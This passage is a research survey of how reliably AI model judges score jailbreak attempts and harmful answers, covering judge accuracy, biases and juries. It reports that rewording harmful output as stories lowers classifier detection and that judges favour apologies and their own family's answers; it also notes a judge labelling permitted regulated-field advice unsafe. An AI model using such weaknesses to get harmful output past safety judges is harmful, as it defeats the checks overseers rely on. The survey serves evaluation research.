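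*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a judge designed with empty answers in mind. The judge scores harm from 0 to 1 based on whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. It has two versions, a written rubric for a general-purpose model and a model trained for the task. On average, both versions' scores were closer to people's scores than those of any other automated judge tested. Easy-to-score refusals can make this average look good, so Souly and colleagues also calculated it for the answers that people had scored above zero. The rubric version was the most accurate on partly harmful answers. Among the older judges, only HarmBench's gave scores reasonably close to people's on every type of jailbreak.

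Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, reran the HarmBench classifier on the 596 answers in its original validation set, each labelled by three people. Gao also had three small general-purpose models judge the same answers, using a short prompt. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the attack success rate that each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
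|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.901 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.621 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.571 | 3% |

The classifier missed only seven of the 270 harmful answers but wrongly flagged 52 harmless ones, which gives a kappa of about 0.80. The smallest model was hardly more accurate than a program that never flags anything, which would be right 55% of the time.

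The table shows that changing the judge can change the reported success rate on identical answers from 3% to 53%. It doesn't show that trained classifiers are generally better judges than general-purpose models, because the three general models are small, Gao ran them in a compressed form and did not tune the prompt, and the answers come from the classifier's own validation set.

### Newer judges

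JailMeter, a judge proposed by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, is designed to remove irrelevant text from an answer before judging it. It splits the answer into short passages and selects those relevant to the original request. It then uses two further prompts to score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and revises the selection until the combined score stops improving. It uses a final prompt to judge whether the remaining text fulfils the request. GPT-4o mini performs all these steps.

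The researchers tested it on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, after removing any that contained a refusal phrase. People had labelled 73 of them harmful.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.3% | 53.5% | 84.9% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| Method using Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |

A program that never flags anything would also be 77.9% accurate. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier are almost equally accurate, but the classifier found most of the harmful answers, while StrongREJECT missed about three-quarters of them.

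JailMeter had an advantage in this test because its final prompt defines harm much as the human labellers did, while the other judges were designed around different definitions. The final prompt alone, without any filtering, reached 87.9% accuracy. Filtering added about nine points, but part of JailMeter's lead over the older judges comes from the shared definition.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) offers a more independent comparison. It tested six judges on two human-labelled datasets and used the same underlying model for every judge that needed one. The six included JailMeter, but JADES performed best overall. JADES scores an answer part by part (Chu, Li and colleagues, *JADES*, 2025). StrongREJECT and HarmBench also agreed well with the human labels on both datasets, so StrongREJECT's 26% recall in the JailMeter test is not typical.

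Lin and colleagues tested judges on a much larger dataset, HAJailBench. It contains 11,100 human-labelled answers from 11 model configurations, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The answers respond to 100 harmful requests, which testers sent directly or reworded with one of 11 jailbreak methods. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.76. The guard models did far worse, with kappas of 0.35 for ShieldGemma 9B, 0.05 for ShieldGemma 2B and −0.01 for Llama Guard 3, which is no better than chance.

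Lin and colleagues' own judge uses a debate in which one copy of a small model argues that the answer is harmful, another defends it, and a third decides. With Qwen3 14B in all three roles, kappa was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three, and it fell slightly with further rounds. The judge's agreement is close to GPT-4o's, at a little under half the cost.

The way Lin and colleagues checked their labels may have inflated GPT-4o's score. One person scored each answer from 1 to 10, and two more people reviewed it only if that score, GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's spanned more than two points. The reviewers couldn't see the models' scores, but they only reviewed human mistakes that differed clearly from those scores, not mistakes that matched them. The corrections therefore tended to bring the labels closer to GPT-4o's, although this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between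 GPT-4o's 0.76 and the guard models' scores.

### Agreement in recent safety papers

Most safety papers use one judge model without comparing it with others, check it against people on a sample, and rely on it for the rest. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta et al., 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge answers to persuasive requests in four Indian languages. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao et al., 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in a study of how rewording or translating a harmful request changes the answer. *EUDAIMONIA*, the study of unhealthy attachment to chatbots, used Claude Opus 4.6 and checked it twice.

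| Study | Answers checked | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, first check | 90 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, second check | 180 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| *IndicSafeEval* | 100 per language | 0.81 to 1.00 | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | 185 | 0.86 | One annotator |

In *IndicSafe* and *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. *EUDAIMONIA*'s first check covered only 90 answers, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.76 is well within sampling error. The two highest figures in the table have no human comparison, so it isn't clear whether they reflect better judges or easier answers.

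Some of these figures also measure something slightly different from what the study later reports. Mondal and colleagues rated answers from 1 to 5. When they checked the judge, they counted a score of 3 or more as unsafe, but their attack success rates count only 4 and 5. If a person gives an answer a 4 and the judge gives it a 3, the check records a match, yet the judge's success rate leaves the answer out. (Their table and text also give different kappas for Bengali, 0.89 and 0.84.)

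Some of the disagreement in *IndicSafe* may be harmless. GPT-4o's instructions allow it to label an appropriate refusal either "safe" or "refusal", so GPT-4o and a person could choose different labels while agreeing that the answer did no harm. Unsafe answers labelled safe are more worrying. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 33 of these (8.25%) in a separate review of 400 answers, along with 15 harmless answers labelled unsafe (3.8%). If GPT-4o flagged the same share of this sample as of the whole collection (18.7%), it flagged about 75 answers, of which about 60 were unsafe. It would then have caught only about two-thirds of the roughly 93 unsafe answers in the sample.

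Judges can also report similar rates of harm while flagging different answers. Zhou and colleagues gave 250 answers to both Claude and GPT-4o. Claude flagged 21 and GPT-4o flagged 19. They agreed on 95.2% of the answers, which implies that only 14 answers were flagged by both. The choice of judge hardly changed the overall rate in this case, but it would have given anyone looking for particular failures a noticeably different list.

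In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 broke their rules in 28.5% of checks when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and in 41.2% when GPT-5.4 was. On the second set of human labels, GPT-5.4's kappa was only 0.44. The researchers had refined the wording of the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, which may have put GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage. A newer and stronger model doesn't necessarily judge well with a prompt written for a different model.

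### The "coin flip" audit

Schwinn and colleagues write that judges perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip" when testers are trying to provoke harmful answers.

The researchers drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests at random and tested them on four open-weight models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, both directly and with four jailbreak methods. The trained version of StrongREJECT then scored every answer, and only answers with a score above 0.5 went to human raters. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves, and workers hired through the labelling company Labelbox labelled 4,272 after passing a ten-item quiz. The ratings ran from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and anything from 3 up counted as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the decisions on whether an answer was harmful.

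The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. For the main comparison, they used 2,746 answers, chosen so that half of those from each combination of model and method were harmful. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time.

The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Changing the score above which a judge labels an answer harmful wouldn't have helped much. JailJudge scored a random harmful answer from Llama higher than a random harmless one with a probability between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the method, and guessing would give 0.5. The judges' average scores weren't clearly related to the human ratings either.

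These errors can reverse the ranking of jailbreak methods. Testers often count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the answers collected for it, so the chance of a false success grows with the number of answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless answers to the same request. One method in the audit can collect up to 10,000 answers per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before concluding that the tested model has failed.

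*A Coin Flip for Safety* contains some conflicting numbers. It gives the total as 6,642 labels in most places and 6,442 in one. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because it is the sum of the two batches and also appears in the paper's abstract at the machine-learning conference ICML. The judges' average accuracy is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which reverses the percentages. If the counts are correct, people found only about 22% of the answers flagged by StrongREJECT harmful, which fits the paper's remark that the number of answers falls as the harm rating rises.

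### What the coin flip does and doesn't mean

The audit doesn't show that these judges are wrong about half of all answers. Suppose a safety test produces 1,000 answers, of which 800 are plain refusals and 200 are hard to judge, with half of those 200 harmful. A judge that recognises every refusal and guesses on the rest is right about 900 answers, or 90%, but its precision and recall are both 50%. A judge can therefore do well in a typical validation study, which includes the 800 refusals, and still perform close to chance in the audit, because Schwinn and colleagues measured performance on something like the 200.

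But leaving out refusals can't explain everything. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also removed them, and the HarmBench classifier still correctly flagged 85% of the harmful answers in their test and correctly cleared 79% of the harmless ones. On a set with equal numbers of each, it would have been right about 82% of the time.

Schwinn and colleagues attribute the poor results to distribution shift. Jailbreaks may distort a model's wording, for example, and different models write differently. But distortion from jailbreaks can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests, which involve no jailbreak, were among the hardest to judge.

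The selection of answers may matter more, because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the audit, and other judges are likely to flag them too. If a judge still caught 85% of the harmful answers but passed only 25% of these harmless ones, it would be right 55% of the time on the balanced set. The audit is therefore good evidence of whether other judges can correct StrongREJECT's false alarms, but much weaker evidence of their accuracy on an ordinary sample. It also can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers StrongREJECT had passed.

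The choice of judges also limits the result. All four are older open models, unlike the recent general-purpose models behind the kappas of 0.64 to 0.86. Schwinn and colleagues left closed models out of the audit, partly because providers change or withdraw them without notice and harmful requests often led to account suspensions. In Lin and colleagues' dataset, which also covers many models and jailbreak methods, Llama Guard 3 performed at chance level while GPT-4o did well. Much of the apparent conflict in the evidence thus comes from testing different judges on different answers. Running current models on the audit's public data would show how much of the problem remains.

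The audit still matters for published success rates, particularly those that depend on the judges it tested. Refusals are easy to recognise, so whether a test reports a success rate of 10% or 30% depends largely on how the judge labels disputed answers. A high agreement score on a sample full of refusals is weak evidence that the judge labels those answers correctly.

### When judges agree and are wrong

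Running several judges and trusting the answers on which they agree might seem a cheap alternative to human labels. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with a score for agreement among judges. If *p* is the share of judges that call an answer harmful, the score is

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

with the terms for *p* = 0 or 1 taken as zero. Four judges who all give the same verdict score 1, a three-to-one split scores about 0.19, and an even split scores 0. The researchers averaged this score for each of the 100 requests and compared it with the judges' accuracy. High agreement did not reliably go with high accuracy. For several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently at odds with the human labels.

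Judges this inaccurate will sometimes all be wrong by chance. If four judges were each right 55% of the time and erred independently, at most one of them would be right on about 24% of the 2,746 answers, or about 660. The researchers found 971 such answers. They also found that when every other judge was wrong about an answer, judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time.

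Wrong human labels could produce the same pattern, because several good judges would then all disagree with the same wrong label. The researchers' review of 90 assignments suggests that about 5% of labels are wrong. That would be about 330 of the 6,642 answers, too few to account for all 971. The judges therefore seem to have all misjudged most of these answers.

Schwinn and colleagues also propose ReliableBench, a smaller test set of the 41 requests on which the judges did best. The judges' average accuracy on it is 70%. The researchers chose the requests using the same human labels they used to calculate this figure, so accuracy on new answers would probably be somewhat lower. A safety test limited to easily judged requests may also leave out subtler harms, such as propaganda, which the researchers suspect are harder for judges to recognise than explicit violence.

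## What biases do model judges show?

Judges that make the same mistake about an answer may share a bias, meaning a tendency to err in one direction on answers of a certain kind. Random errors partly cancel out in an overall rate of harm, because some harmful answers pass and some harmless ones are flagged, but biased errors add up. To find a bias, researchers usually change only one thing that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, and count how many verdicts change. They can also change something that *should* affect the verdict, such as the definition of harm, and count how many stay the same.

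Some verdicts change for no reason at all. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, sent judges the same comparisons twice with the randomness setting at zero, and GPT-4 Turbo still changed 5.7% of its verdicts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, allow for this by subtracting the changes that a plain repeat produces:

bias = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on a repeat

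If 9% of verdicts change after an edit and 4% change when the judge is run again on the same input, the edit accounts for about five percentage points. Many studies of judges don't measure how often verdicts change without an edit, so part of the bias they report may be noise.

### Apologies and other surface features

Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so an apology is a useful clue that an answer is safe. But a model can also apologise and then answer anyway. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested how 11 judges, all from 2024 or earlier, handle this, using 2,303 pairs of answers on subjects such as misinformation, toxicity and self-harm. They added a fixed sentence of apology and refusal to the start of an answer and left the rest unchanged.

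In one test, the judge compared each answer with a copy that had an apology added and decided which was safer. The correct verdict was always a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the copy won minus the share that the original won. A second, more realistic test used answers from two different models. The researchers added the apology to every answer from one model and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They also measured how much win rates changed when they swapped the order of the two answers.

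| Judge | Apology: answer against its own copy | Apology: two models' answers | Order: two models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

(All figures are percentage points. In the last column, a positive number means that the judge favours the first answer and a negative one that it favours the second.)

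The highest figure, which the paper's abstract gives as 98%, shows that GPT-4 Turbo consistently prefers answers with an apology, but not that this preference is strong enough to outweigh real differences in safety. The two answers in that test differ only in the apology, so even a very slight preference can decide every comparison. The 15-point shift in the second test is a better guide to the practical effect, and it is still large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

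Other surface features mattered less. A fake citation lowered a model's win rate by up to eight points, and a chatty offer of further help made almost no difference. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword each answer at greater length without changing its meaning, win rates moved by no more than about two points, usually downwards. Earlier studies found that judges favour long answers, but longer answers often contain more information. Norman and colleagues also found almost no link between length and verdict in their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011, although they tested general chatbot answers rather than safety.

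How often a judge agrees with people doesn't reliably predict whether it resists these effects. Agreement with the human labels ranged from 62% to 71%. The larger model in a family usually agreed more often than the smaller one, but it wasn't consistently more resistant. If most of the safe answers in a validation set begin with an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will score well on that set but misjudge a model that apologises before giving harmful advice.

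Newer judges may be less easily swayed, though much of the evidence concerns general questions. Lukassen and colleagues compared language models with typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. When the researchers rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were less biased overall, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

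### The same answer as a story

Style can also affect a judge that sees only one answer at a time. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the changes in style hardly affected how harmful people found the answers.

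The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original form, 12 when they were rewritten as news reports and 18 as stories. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 on the originals to 35 on the stories and WildGuard's from 1 to 6, while Llama Guard 3 missed 2 originals and 1 story. Rewriting the answers as bulleted lists made little difference to any of the four classifiers. The HarmBench classifier also raised fewer false alarms on stories (7 instead of 11), so the narrative style seems to have made it less likely to flag any answer, harmful or not.

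With only 50 harmful answers, the smaller changes could easily be chance, but a rise from 6 to 18 on the same content probably isn't. This matters when comparing jailbreak methods, because some ask for the dangerous material as fiction, and the HarmBench classifier would tend to underestimate how often those methods succeed. The test is weaker evidence about which judge is best. Llama Guard 3 was right on 92% of the original answers but did no better than chance on the much larger set that Lin and colleagues collected. Eiras and colleagues also point out that the newer judges may have had these or similar answers in their training data.

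People can also mislead judges on purpose, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety if someone had a reason to influence the verdicts.

### Language and subject

A fair judge should give the same verdict on an answer and its translation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested this on 300 answers that gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance, hiring and visas, and 56 answers to requests about violence and other obvious harms. They translated the English answers with Google Translate into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu, and asked six judges whether each version was safe. The table shows how often each judge's verdicts matched across the six languages, with Krippendorff's alpha correcting for chance agreement.

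| Judge | Advice: matching verdicts | Advice: alpha | Violence: matching verdicts | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.67% | 0.09 | 94.62% | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.75% | 0.29 | 95.47% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.25% | 0.46 | 94.67% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.07% | 0.51 | 97.39% | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.04% | 0.58 | 93.82% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | – | 84.61% | 0.50 |

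Command A's verdicts on advice match across languages 98.67% of the time but have an alpha of only 0.09. These two figures imply that it gave the rarer verdict, presumably "unsafe", about 13 times in 1,800, and that when it gave that verdict in one language, it gave it again in another only about 10% of the time. On violence, Command A's equivalent figure is about 40%, and most of the other judges did much better.

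Poor translations and ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the changes. The researchers left the randomness settings at their defaults and did not measure how often a repeat run changed the verdict. But both problems should also affect the answers about violence, where all five judges that can be compared had a higher alpha. This may be because answers about violence contain clearer signals. The model that wrote them mostly refused, and a refusal is easier to recognise in any language than a missing warning. In one case, Gemini called the Hindi version of an answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but called the English original safe although it lacked the same warning.

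Different judges disagreed even more about advice. In English, their alpha was −0.04 for advice and 0.60 for violence. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while other judges rated nearly all of it safe. The prompt asked whether the response was safe but didn't specify whether such advice was allowed, so the disagreement reflects a difference over policy as much as a mistake by one of the judges.

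Judges also handle some of the more obvious harms worse than others. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), the HarmBench classifier mostly missed misinformation, while OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged refusals about weapons. They also ranked the safety of two tested models differently. Dialect can also bias verdicts within a single language, as the earlier studies of African-American English found.

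### Fixed ideas of harm

A prompt that contains a policy gives the impression that the judge applies it. Alloula and colleagues tested whether 13 judges, including three guard models, actually use what the prompt tells them. They scored most of the results with F1, which has the formula

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A judge with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75% has an F1 of about 0.67.

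Many developers include a few labelled examples in the prompt. The researchers tried two to four correctly labelled examples, and then the same kind of examples with the labels swapped.

| Examples in the prompt | Requests in four languages | Requests with new slang or events | Sorry-Bench answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Correct | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Wrong | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

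Correctly labelled examples helped slightly on two datasets and hurt on the third, Sorry-Bench. Wrongly labelled examples made almost no difference on the first two, which suggests that the judges made little use of the labels. The drop on Sorry-Bench came from a minority of the judges, mostly weak ones.

Facts that were new to a judge were more useful. The middle column covers 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2025, later than most of the judges' training data. One example is a question about why people online keep writing "learn Chinese", a taunt telling struggling athletes they may soon be playing in China. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average. Command A gained 0.19, which made it competitive with much stronger models, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explaining regional terms in the four-language set made no consistent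 difference, probably because the judges could already interpret most of the terms.

Alloula and colleagues then changed the definition of harm. Their standard policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. For most of these, it permits neutral information and prohibits content that promotes or depicts the harm. One altered version classed everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. Another classed any mention of the five subjects as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services. On the four-language set, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions. They changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy was up to 15 percentage points lower than under the standard policy.

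With the standard policy, removing the definition from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about two points. The judges seem to have learned a similar policy in training, so they did well whether or not they used the one in the prompt. A validation study that uses a conventional policy therefore can't show whether a judge follows the policy in its prompt.

The judges could follow an unusual rule when it was unrelated to their normal definition of safety. When the researchers declared ball sports unsafe and everything else safe, most judges correctly labelled over 95% of sports-related and neutral texts. Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron guard model did worse, probably because their training tied them more firmly to one definition of harm. The Claude models still mislabelled 15% to 35% of harmful requests unrelated to sport, which were "safe" under this rule.

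Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "A" and "B", and removing any mention of safety, more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed with the definition. This suggests that the words trigger the learned policy. However, the new prompt also listed the rules for A and B separately under each subject, which may have made them easier to follow. The change made almost no difference under the standard policy, so trying it seems fairly low-risk.

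It isn't always bad for a judge to depart from a strange definition, since a policy that calls all self-harm content safe could be a mistake or an attempt at misuse. But a platform that chooses its own rules needs to know whether the judge applies them. A site that adds age to its protected characteristics, for example, should test the judge on comments like the one about pensioners, where its policy differs from the usual one. Overall agreement can't replace this test, because Alloula and colleagues found no significant relationship between a judge's accuracy and how closely it follows a changed definition. GPT-5.2 was among the most adaptable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least.

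### The order of two answers

Model judges that compare two answers can pick a different winner when the answers are swapped. In the safety comparisons by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, order changed win rates by up to 29 points, more than any other feature they tested. Some judges favoured the first answer and others the second. This bias doesn't arise when a judge sees one answer at a time, as in most measurements of attack success.

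Many recent models are much less sensitive to the order of the answers, but the improvement is uneven. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. Among models from 2025 and early 2026, the gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Lukassen and colleagues report that their five judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

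The effect also depends on the task, so a low figure for one kind of text may not hold for another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in the study by Norman and colleagues, which used chatbot answers. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, 908 of the model's verdicts depended on order. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in only one.

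Running the judge again with the answers in the same order won't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability above 0.95, yet they had two of the largest order effects.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This doubles the number of judgments and can leave few usable verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four open-weight model families released in 2024 and found that 55.4% of comparisons changed winner after a swap. Choosing at random would produce about 50%, so these judges were partly following position. The discarded verdicts may have had little value, though. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges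 chose between answers with a known correct choice. Their verdicts were right 60% to 69% of the time when order made no difference, but only 47% to 51% when it did, which is no better than guessing.

### Favouring their own answers

Developers often use a model to judge its own answers or those of a closely related model. The judge may score its own answers highly because it is biased or because they are better. To distinguish these explanations, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score for each of its own answers with an independent estimate of the answer's quality.

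Awuni and colleagues show that comparing a judge's win rates for its own family and for other families can be misleading, because the families' answers differ in quality. In their general question-answering test, Qwen's answers were the best of the four families and Yi's were the worst. With a Qwen judge, Qwen's answers won 62% of comparisons and other families' answers won 46%. With a Yi judge, Yi's answers won 49.7% and the others won 50.1%. Yet both judges favoured their own family by about the same amount. When the other three families judged the same answers, Qwen's won 54.4% and Yi's won 42.1%, about 7.6 points less in each case than with the family's own judge. This advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families.

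These judges saw only answers from related models, not their own. On medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found this preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

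Hiding authors' names may do little to reduce judges' preference for their own model family because the wording of the answers stays familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge and found that text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable, per word or word fragment, as text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This fits the other results but doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

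The evidence from safety verdicts is much more limited. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, compared failure rates under several judges and found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards models from their own families. *MHSafeEval* (2026), on mental-health conversations, also reports no self-preference, but its check is hard to interpret. The researchers expected a biased GPT judge to agree with a Gemini judge more often about GPT's answers than about other models' answers. But if the GPT judge were excusing harmful GPT answers that Gemini flagged, the two would agree less often.

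Two results described earlier could reflect self-preference, but both have other possible explanations. In the *EUDAIMONIA* study, a Claude judge was more lenient towards Claude Opus 5.5 than a GPT judge was, but the GPT judge may have been stricter with every model. In the translation study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers and, as a judge, gave each piece of advice the same safety verdict in all six languages. However, Llama and Gemma, which wrote none of the answers, were almost as uniform. To test for self-preference, researchers would need judges from several model families to assess the same answers from each family, as in the study by Awuni and colleagues, with human safety labels for comparison.

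A judge's verdict may also depend on how the answer is presented. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tended to rate an action as less risky when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it. Simply telling the models that the action was theirs had little effect. Asking for a safety verdict in a new conversation is therefore safer.

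### When does a jury help?

A jury combines the verdicts of several model judges, usually by majority vote. The idea draws on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Under this theorem, if voters are each right more often than not and err independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

Model judges don't err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much information a jury contains with the formula

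effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, every judge counts in full. If it is 1, the whole jury is worth one judge. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

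The jury was right on 72.0% of the items in one dataset, and its best member was right on 71.8%. In another dataset, the jury was right on 77.7% and its best member on 84.2%. Kohli calculates that a jury of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94% of the items in the first dataset.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar problem on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers for safety training. The table shows the results on 300 pairs.

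| Jury | Average accuracy of its members | Accuracy of majority vote | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 65% | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 65.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 68.0% | 1.4 |
| All 11 models | 67% | 71.3% | 3.1 |

The three leading models come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote was less accurate than the three models were on average. Using judges from different providers therefore does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Adding the small models helped because they made different mistakes, but the full jury of 11 was only about as accurate as an average member of the leading three. With 300 pairs, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the exact ranking of the juries is uncertain.

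Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, as in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels in another dataset and found little effect on the correlation among small open-weight judges. This result is less reassuring for the leading models. They make fewer errors of their own, so wrong labels would account for a larger proportion of the errors they appear to share.

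Juries work best when their members have opposite biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Llama 3 70B, which favoured the first answer by 18 points, with Claude 3 Sonnet, which favoured the second by 16, and Command R Plus, which was mostly unaffected by the other surface features. This jury was much less sensitive to these features than most individual judges, and less sensitive than juries made up of all the large or all the small models. Apologies and order still affected it. The researchers chose its members using the same tests they later used to evaluate it, so its advantage might be smaller on new data.

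A jury can also help a team that has no human labels to show which judge is best. Picking one model risks picking a bad one, and a majority vote will often beat the average member. A team with labels may do as well with the single best judge. *aipsy-judge* (2026) notes that in the psychosis study mentioned earlier, the best judge's kappa was 0.75 and the jury's was 0.74. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tried juries on seven sets of graded answers, and none clearly beat its best member.

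The way a jury combines its scores can also matter. Suppose three judges rate an answer's harm from 1 to 5, and an average of 3.5 or more counts as harmful. If two judges give it 4 and a very lenient one gives it 1, the average is 3 and the answer passes. A majority vote would have flagged it. *aipsy-judge* warns of this problem in tests of psychological safety, where one judge's failure to notice harm can pull down the average. Weighting the judges can help. In *CAREBench*, the jury's kappa with human labels was 0.55 when its members were weighted and 0.50 when they counted equally.

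No method of combining votes can correct an error that every judge makes. Teams sometimes have people check only the answers on which a jury disagrees, which leaves these errors unchecked. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on the first dataset, they were wrong about 9% of the time, and the same problem appeared in the audit's safety requests. People should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

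## Can model-written critiques and explanations stand in for human review?

A person who checks a judge's verdicts often sees written reasoning beside them. A *label* assigns a category, such as "unsafe". A *critique* describes what is wrong with a text, and an *explanation* gives the reason for a label. For the answer about the padlocked shed, the critique might be that the remark about the shackle would help a burglar, and the explanation might be that partial help counts as harmful under the policy. A model can assign the right label but criticize the wrong sentence, or give a sensible explanation for a verdict it reached for some other reason.

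Developers use critiques to train models and to help human reviewers find problems. Platforms and researchers use explanations to justify verdicts. A critique containing a false claim may still improve a training example, but it could mislead a reviewer. If a platform uses an explanation to justify removing a post, the explanation needs to be true.

### Training a model on its own critiques

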